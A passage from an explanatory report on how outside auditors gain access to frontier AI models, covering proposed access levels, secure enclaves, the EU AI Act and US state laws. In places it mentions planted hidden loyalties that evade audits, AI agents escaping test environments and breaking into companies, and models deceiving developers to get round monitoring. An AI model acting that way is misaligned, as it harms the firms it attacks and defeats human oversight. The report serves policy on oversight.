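These results suggest that an auditor may gain more from flexible ways of querying a model than from its activations, and that such querying burdens the developer less. But the results come from one small agent with ready-made tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use a tool that had produced good evidence, so a skilled human team might learn more from the internals. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has a stake in how much access auditors need, though the team has released the models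 and code for others to check.

Other experiments support deeper access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty, even when the auditors knew what would trigger it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that altered a model's activations and often found substantial bias where black-box tests had found little. Deeper access therefore helps auditors find some flaws with some tools, but not reliably. An auditor will make a stronger case by naming the test it wants to run and the access that test needs than by asking for white-box access in general.

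### Three attempts at a standard

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026, each including everything in the level below. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

AL1 gives the auditor black-box access before release, including to checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the raw chain of thought, and the auditor can have the classifiers turned off. The auditor also receives the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of safety measures, and the developer's statements about its internal tests. The access lasts at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

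At AL2, the auditor can also fine-tune the model, see output probabilities and classifier responses, and read detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods. This level might suit a model significantly more capable than the last. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports and transcripts, with more than 20 business days to study them. Charnock and colleagues would consider AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results, or when technical tools can protect the developer's secrets.

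The paper bases these levels partly on the EU Code's wording on adequate access and partly on what developers had already done. For instance, OpenAI had previously let outsiders fine-tune a model and see output probabilities, so the paper counts both as the state of the art. It reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an external auditor trying white-box access on a closed model. It describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach, but even AL1, the lowest level, requires more time than most auditors have had.

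*Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, starts from the conclusion an auditor wants to reach. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit and what could still be wrong. Its cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What could still escape the auditor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, output probabilities, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
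| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety arguments, records of computer use, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

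The levels cover the whole company because an accurate assessment of one model can still give a wrong picture of the developer. A company might submit its best-behaved product while its staff use a riskier model internally, or change a filter after the audit ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. It also recommends that an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

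The third proposal, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), concentrates on the developer's risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, including some from AI developers and auditors. Its matrix rates eight kinds of access against a list of threats. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the authors saw no connection.

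| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

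Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, and that querying and evaluation data are the least risky. They pair each threat with precautions, such as passwords that expire automatically when an evaluation ends. The ratings reflect the experts' judgement, which the authors call indicative, and don't measure how likely an attack is. The row for reading internals covers everything from a few activations to the full weights, so a developer could cite its "high" rating for theft against a request that involves no weights.

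The three proposals also use similar labels for different kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues borrow AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but move the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. Output probabilities are in AL2 in both of those papers, but in AAL-1 in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A contract that promises "level 1 access" could therefore start a new dispute, and the parties would do better to list each item the auditor can access.

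None of the proposals is a fully neutral standard. Charnock and colleagues rely heavily on precedents that developers set. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if companies adopted its proposal. RUSI brought both sides together, but Google supported the project, and its matrix includes ratings for the dangers of access but not for the benefits.

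Both sides could still accept one idea from the assurance levels, that an auditor should claim only what its access supports. A developer that offered three weeks of queries would get a report that the auditor found no evidence of a certain danger in three weeks of queries. If the developer wanted the auditor to confirm that its internal tests were sound, it would have to provide enough access to repeat them. This wouldn't force developers to grant access, but it would make limited access less useful for publicity.

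### Ways to go deeper without giving up secrets

The simplest way to protect a model is to have the auditor work at the developer's offices, or on computers that the developer owns and monitors, so that the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work to remote access but thought it infeasible for now, because governments would resist foreign inspectors and no global authority could overrule them. This problem applies mainly to compulsory inspections, since voluntary visits don't need such an authority. METR and Redwood Research, for example, worked at OpenAI's offices in 2026.

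An auditor can also work remotely through a controlled interface. In one design, the developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data. The auditor uses these to write tests and submits the code, and the developer runs it on the real model and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call an interface that can run any such test "de facto white-box" access. Designing one is hard because the results can leak information, so they recommend a procedure for developers to contest particular requests.

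A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can process data without revealing it to the machine's owner. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute using Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small systems not in commercial use. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical option, though they didn't know whether the technique would work for models with billions of parameters. They thought computing directly on encrypted data, which would need no protected chip, was far from ready for modern language models.

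The remaining risk comes from what auditors remember. Companies planning a merger face the same problem and often use a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An auditor can similarly assign separate teams to different developers. Casper and colleagues add that because rival companies regularly recruit a developer's employees, those employees may pose a greater risk than auditors.

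METR described its version of this separation in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For each evaluation, METR makes a private copy of its testing code that only the people involved can open. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that they can reveal information by confirming that METR does not have access to a model, or by betting on a public prediction market.

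METR also keeps a log of mistakes and near misses, and has a SOC 2 Type I certification. This standard security assessment checks whether an organisation's controls are well designed at a given moment, but not how well they work over time.

### Protecting the auditor's tests

Most of these methods protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the auditor has secrets too, and that an evaluation isn't trustworthy unless both sides can keep theirs. They define a privacy problem as an overlap between the set of information the developer wants to keep private, P(D), and the set the auditor requires from the developer, R(A). The problem is mutual if the auditor's private information, P(A), also overlaps with what the developer requires, R(D).

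The auditor mainly needs to hide its test questions and scoring methods. If the questions get into a model's training data, a high score may only mean that the model has seen them before. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept another set off the company's servers. Some tests also contain dangerous information, for example about cyberattacks.

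Bucknall and colleagues compare Volkswagen to an AI developer that tailors its model to a known test. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls properly only during that test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

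The developer needs to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The obvious way to check is to watch the auditor work, but this can expose the auditor's questions even if the developer has no wish to see them. If the auditor works on the developer's computers, the developer can see everything the auditor types. With the mock-model design, the developer reads and approves the auditor's code. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep records of their queries, but an auditor may be unable to verify that they keep this promise.

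One objection to auditors keeping their tests secret is that it makes audits worse. After ARC Evals tested one of its early models, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but suggest that they share that knowledge with the auditor instead of asking to see the tests. The auditor might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew. Others object that the public can't judge a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an independent body could accredit auditors.

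They don't offer a finished protocol, but an enclave could provide much of what they want. The developer and auditor would first agree on what may leave the enclave, such as scores and a limited number of transcripts. The developer would load the encrypted model, along with a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the weights. The auditor would load its encrypted tests. Before either side released its key, the hardware would give both a signed statement of the software it was running, so both could check that the software would enforce the agreed limits and not copy their secrets. The enclave would then run the tests and release only the agreed results.

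Testing a model inside an enclave would suit a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended investigation, in which the auditor reads each transcript before deciding what to try next. An early demonstration was able to run only standard benchmarks, and it required showing the auditor the model's architecture. Proving that the model in the enclave is the one customers later use would require a further guarantee, which Bucknall and colleagues expect only in the longer term.

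A neutral intermediary could do a similar job without new technology. It would see both the model and the tests, confirm to the developer that the auditor kept to the rules, and confirm to the auditor that nobody copied its questions. Both sides would have to trust it, and the developer would have to give up some control. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that auditors can insist on such terms while evaluations are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes them can refuse to take part.

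## What EU law requires developers to open

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to open a model for testing and to fine developers that refuse. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers. Other auditors depend on the Code of Practice and on whatever access they can negotiate.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Act calls developers "providers". The Commission's powers cover their general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into products. Developers of the most capable models must also test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

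*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This can include evaluation data. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the Commission's AI Office can't judge a developer without reliable information about its models.

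Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers access to the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers under Article 91 are insufficient to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without requesting information first. The most likely trigger for such an investigation is an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and can request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

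That wording doesn't mention weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, does. The European Commission can ask for access to the weights and the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would protect the Commission's test questions.

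The access must still be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a developer can object that a test of chatbot answers doesn't need the model's weights. The developer might also argue that the regulation goes further than the article it implements, which the courts would have to decide.

Developers can also object to a particular expert. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the requirement could be a problem for METR and Apollo Research, which gained much of their experience by working with developers.

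The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before using either article. Before an Article 92 request, its purpose is to learn more about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Neither article sets a timetable for the dialogue or requires the two sides to reach an agreement.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before any fine, the developer gets the Commission's preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

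The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or order its recall. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Developers in the EU therefore negotiate access knowing that they could face these penalties.

### Trade secrets

Article 78 of the Act deals with confidentiality. Its aim, set out in *Recital 167*, is to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and confidential business information while authorities do their work. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a system in which sensitive information goes to a narrow audience under confidentiality and the public gets a summary of the training content. A developer can therefore give the Commission a trade secret without publishing it, which weakens a common objection to access.

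Once proceedings have begun, the Commission can require a developer to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the developer fails to comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a real secret if an overriding interest justifies it, but must first give the owner a week to object.

A company facing a fine can normally see the evidence against it. Under the regulation, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts may read unredacted documents but its own staff may not, an arrangement similar to a clean team.

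Under the regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents agrees that the other side may get access to them on these terms. If an auditor's evidence against a developer includes secret test questions, the developer's outside experts could read them.

### Dates, amendments and unreleased models

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers took effect. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period. The main amendment of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 101.

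The AI Office has other powers over AI systems, the products built on models. If the same company makes the model and the product, the office can inspect its premises and interview people under Article 75a, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention interviews or inspections. An investigation into a developer's chatbot might therefore let the office question staff, which an evaluation of the underlying model would not.

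How far the Commission's powers reach before a model's release is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* prints beside the article, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that Article 92 doesn't cover a model it uses only internally, even its most dangerous one. The Commission could reply that its power to keep a model off the market would be of little use if it couldn't examine the model first. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and unreleased models are often the ones auditors most want to see.

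### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), commits developers that sign it to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to the developers' own tests, with two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have been through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

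The other exception applies if a developer can't find a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. During the drafting, *Position Statement*, by the European think tank interface, proposed a failed four-week search as the only exception. The final text suggests a search of the same length but adds the exception for similarly safe models, which a developer can use even when qualified evaluators are available.

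To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, good information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The developer promises qualified evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Under the Code, access can include the chain of thought, activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Information can include the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. Evaluators should also get enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineering help to fix bugs that could make the model look less capable than it is. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

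The Code is firmer about access after release. Once a model is on the market, an "adequate number" of outside evaluators should have free access to its most capable version, that version's chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its selection criteria and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This limit appears only in the passage on testing after release, so an evaluator who wants to publish findings from before release should write that right into the contract. The post-release rules also exempt similarly safe models.

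The AI Office receives much more information than external evaluators do. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must send the office a Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report describes the access and resources that evaluators received, unless the evaluators send that information to the office themselves. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. If no external evaluator tested the model, the developer must explain which exception applies.

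Signatories also promise to send incident records to the office. After a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, a developer has five days from learning of the model's involvement to file an initial report. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Code doesn't require the developer to give these reports to an external auditor.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list, but the Commission doesn't publish a list of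 refusals, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company refused to sign.

Companies that haven't signed the Code must still obey the Act, but can show their compliance in other ways. Signing doesn't prove compliance. The Commission fines developers for breaking the Act, and considers their promises under the Code only when setting the size of the fine.

### A dispute over a "similarly safe" model

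Suppose a developer is about to release an updated model and offers an auditor five days of black-box testing. The developer says the offer is generous because the model is similarly safe to its predecessor and the Code requires no outside testing. The auditor asks for 20 business days, access to the chain of thought and a version of the model without safeguards.

If the developer is right that the exemption applies, the auditor has no claim under the Code. The exemption requires that the developer foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", and have no known differences from it that could materially increase the risk.

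Suppose the old model correctly answered 62% of the questions on a 200-question cybersecurity test and the new one 66%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200), or about 4.8 percentage points. The developer can say that the scores are effectively equal because the four-point gap is smaller than the standard error.

The auditor can reply that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points worse to 13 points better, so the test can't rule out a large improvement. The Code also tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". A small, noisy test is therefore poor support for an exemption.

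With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be about one point, so a four-point gap would almost certainly be real. The developer would then have to rely on another clause, which lets it disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. The developer has little reason to run the bigger test if the smaller one gives it a better argument.

The auditor can also ask what else has changed. A new model that can use more tools or work alone for longer may be more dangerous even if its benchmark score is the same. The exemption also applies to one risk at a time, so a model could be exempt from outside testing for harmful manipulation but still need it for cyberattacks. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

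The developer has most of the evidence an auditor needs to show that it is entitled to access. Without access, the auditor may not know the model's benchmark scores, let alone its architecture. The auditor would do well to ask for the developer's written justification first, because the developer has to prepare one for the AI Office anyway.

If the exemption fails, the developer and auditor must still agree on what "adequate access" means. The developer can rely on the words "as appropriate" and on the need for security. The auditor's best argument comes from the Code's testing rules, which require evaluations to at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. If those people could remove the model's safeguards, an auditor who can only test it with the safeguards in place can't run the required test. Even AL1, the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed,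 would cover everything this auditor asks for.

The auditor has the better case for access to the version without safeguards and for more time, since five days is a quarter of the Code's usual minimum. Access to activations and gradients would be harder to justify.

The developer first decides whether to claim the exemption and whom to let in. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasons, request more information or evaluate the model, and the Commission can impose a fine, which the Court of Justice may review. Under the Code, the auditor has no right to appeal to the AI Office.

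This may all come too late for testing before release. The Model Report isn't due until the model goes on sale, and a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version doesn't have to include the justification for the exemption, so the office might first read that justification three weeks after customers start using the model.

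The auditor can try to get the AI Office's attention sooner. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has set up a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Companies that build on a developer's model have a statutory right to complain. An auditor with evidence of a wider danger could also take it to the scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office or ask the Commission to request information.

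### How the structured dialogue could help

The AI Office could use the structured dialogue for positional bargaining. It might open by asking for the weights and employee-level access and threatening a fine, while the developer insists that its model is exempt and discloses as little as it can. Stalling does little to help the developer avoid a fine, because the Commission normally has five years to impose one, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years. But stalling may still let the developer release the model on schedule, which is what it wants most.

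In interest-based talks, the office would ask what the developer is afraid of. If the developer fears that a model without safeguards could leak, the auditor could test it on the developer's premises. If the developer is worried about delay, the auditor could start by testing the risk of cyberattacks, where the claim of similar safety is weakest. The office could use Article 91 to get the full benchmark results and drop the wider request if those results support the developer.

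The risk of a fine makes this approach more realistic, because it gives a developer more reason to explain its concerns instead of simply refusing. However, Articles 91 and 92 mention only the office and the developer as parties to the dialogue, so the auditor takes part only if they invite it. Without the auditor, they could agree on access that is too shallow for the test. The office could reduce that risk by asking the auditor beforehand which tests it wants to run and what access each one needs.

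### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office has held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "a first tool of choice". The office planned to continue them after August 2026 and use its formal powers where talks weren't enough. The Commission doesn't say whether the dialogues count as structured dialogues under the Act.

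The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks. The Commission hasn't named the recipients.

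Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title could be confusing because, according to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system. Under Article 91, which covers models, the developer "shall supply" the information, and the article doesn't distinguish simple requests from others.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, linked the requests to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Regnier added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure test environments of its own, and says it is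 in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, Arab48 reported. It had announced no finding or penalty from these requests, and a request doesn't imply that a company broke the law. The only publicly known uses of the new powers so far have been requests for information, but Mondaq expects Article 92 evaluations to follow.

### The talks over Mythos

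The EU's best-documented negotiation over a restricted model began before these powers applied. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic would not release it widely. The Commission wanted access for EU bodies too.

OpenAI moved first, confirming on 11 May that it would give the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own cybersecurity model. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reports that the Commission had by then met Anthropic four or five times without result. Regnier publicly contrasted OpenAI's "proactive" offer with the slower talks with Anthropic. OpenAI's offer gave the Commission a precedent to cite, though the two companies were offering different models.

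By early June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, but the two hadn't agreed on terms. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. Bucknall and colleagues' point about mutual privacy applies here because ENISA also had secrets to protect.

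Anthropic may not have been free to share Mythos on its own. It reportedly told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The Commission warned on 14 June that American export controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory, as Euronews reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). If the US government was the obstacle, a better offer from the Commission would not have removed it.

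ENISA got access in September and began testing a newer model, Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the negotiations lasted five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The agreement came less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, but the reports describe it as negotiated and don't mention an Article 92 request. Earlier in the year, Anthropic might have been able to challenge such a request by arguing that Mythos wasn't on the EU market, since in June the British government was the model's only known user outside the United States.

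The Commission had wanted access partly to understand the risks of advanced AI. How much ENISA can learn about these risks depends on whether it can see the model's chain of thought or use a version without safeguards. The public accounts don't cover either point, or whether Anthropic can see what ENISA asks the model.

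## What US law requires developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain serious incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. None of the three laws lets the state order a developer to open a model for testing, a power the European Commission has.

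The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect in January 2027. The newest law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

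The three laws share most of their wording. They cover "frontier models", trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit a year later |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
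| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required by SB 53 | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's 15-day period runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In the other two states, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so continuing to investigate doesn't postpone the deadline. In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

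Every developer of a frontier model must report incidents, but the penalty clauses name only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report appears to face no fine under these laws. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine up to 3%.

### Which incidents count

The laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident also qualifies if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Even if there is no injury or damage, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke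 such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a payments company and does $200 million of damage. Nobody is hurt and the damage is well under $1 billion, so the developer has to report the event only if the deception clause applies. The developer might argue that the agent exploited a software bug and deceived nobody. An auditor might reply that the agent hid its activity from the monitoring system. The developer holds the logs that could resolve the disagreement. Goyal and colleagues pointed out that the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's definition.

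Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) says that after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Even if those events had met the legal definition, California's reporting deadline would not have started until Anthropic found them.

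### Promises in a published framework

The laws call a large developer's safety plan a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including how the developer approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to use any. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Under SB 53, it may lawfully report that none were. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose.

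But if a large developer breaks a promise in its framework, the attorney general can seek a fine. An auditor could therefore ask the developer to put the agreed access in the framework as well as in the contract. If the framework promised outside testers 20 business days with every new model, giving them three would be a violation. The auditor itself couldn't seek the fine, and the developer could change the framework, though it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

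Under these laws, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. Giving the model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can't cite the reporting duty as a reason to refuse auditors access before release.

Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential, but an auditor who knows that one exists can ask the developer for the full assessment.

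### What an Illinois auditor may see

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

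The words "reasonably necessary" could cause the same kind of argument as "adequate access" in Europe. The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, and incident reporting is in a separate section, so a developer could cite the separation to withhold its incident logs. The auditor could reasonably reply that the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and that the auditor needs the logs to check whether the developer followed it. The auditor could also point out that the Act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting. That condition would make little sense if the Illinois audit left incident reporting out.

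The auditor should be able to get evaluation data more easily than model internals. The Act's section on frameworks bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can't judge a statement about test results without seeing the results. But under the Act, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, not whether the model is safe, so a developer could plausibly say that the auditor needs documents and interviews but not activations or weights.

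The auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so it may show that a developer shared very little. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, security and similar interests, and sends the same redacted version to the state. Officials can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. The Act exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain some, but it gives them no explicit right to demand one.

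A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of up to $1 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit at about the same amount, so the fine alone may not persuade a reluctant developer to pay for a thorough audit.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

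### Summaries without the records

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, has criticised these laws for often giving the state a plain-language summary without the power to demand records or send investigators. The texts of the laws largely support this criticism. All three require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None requires the developer to attach logs or transcripts, so a few paragraphs would probably be enough to comply. The laws also give the agency no explicit power to order those records or to inspect the developer's offices.

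The criticism fits SB 53 best. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by rule, and the Act gives information after critical incidents as an example. The office might use this power to require more detail, though a developer could argue that "reporting" doesn't include handing over raw logs. In Illinois, an outsider gets access to internal records, but the developer chooses and pays that outsider.

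The laws also help preserve evidence that the state might obtain by other means. In all three states, developers that redact a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. In California and Illinois, developers also may not stop employees who manage critical safety risks from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general.

By September 2026, the laws' sponsors wanted developers to do more than the laws required. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged developers to agree on a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. The sponsors thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Verifying such an agreement would probably require much deeper access than any of the three laws provides.

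### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

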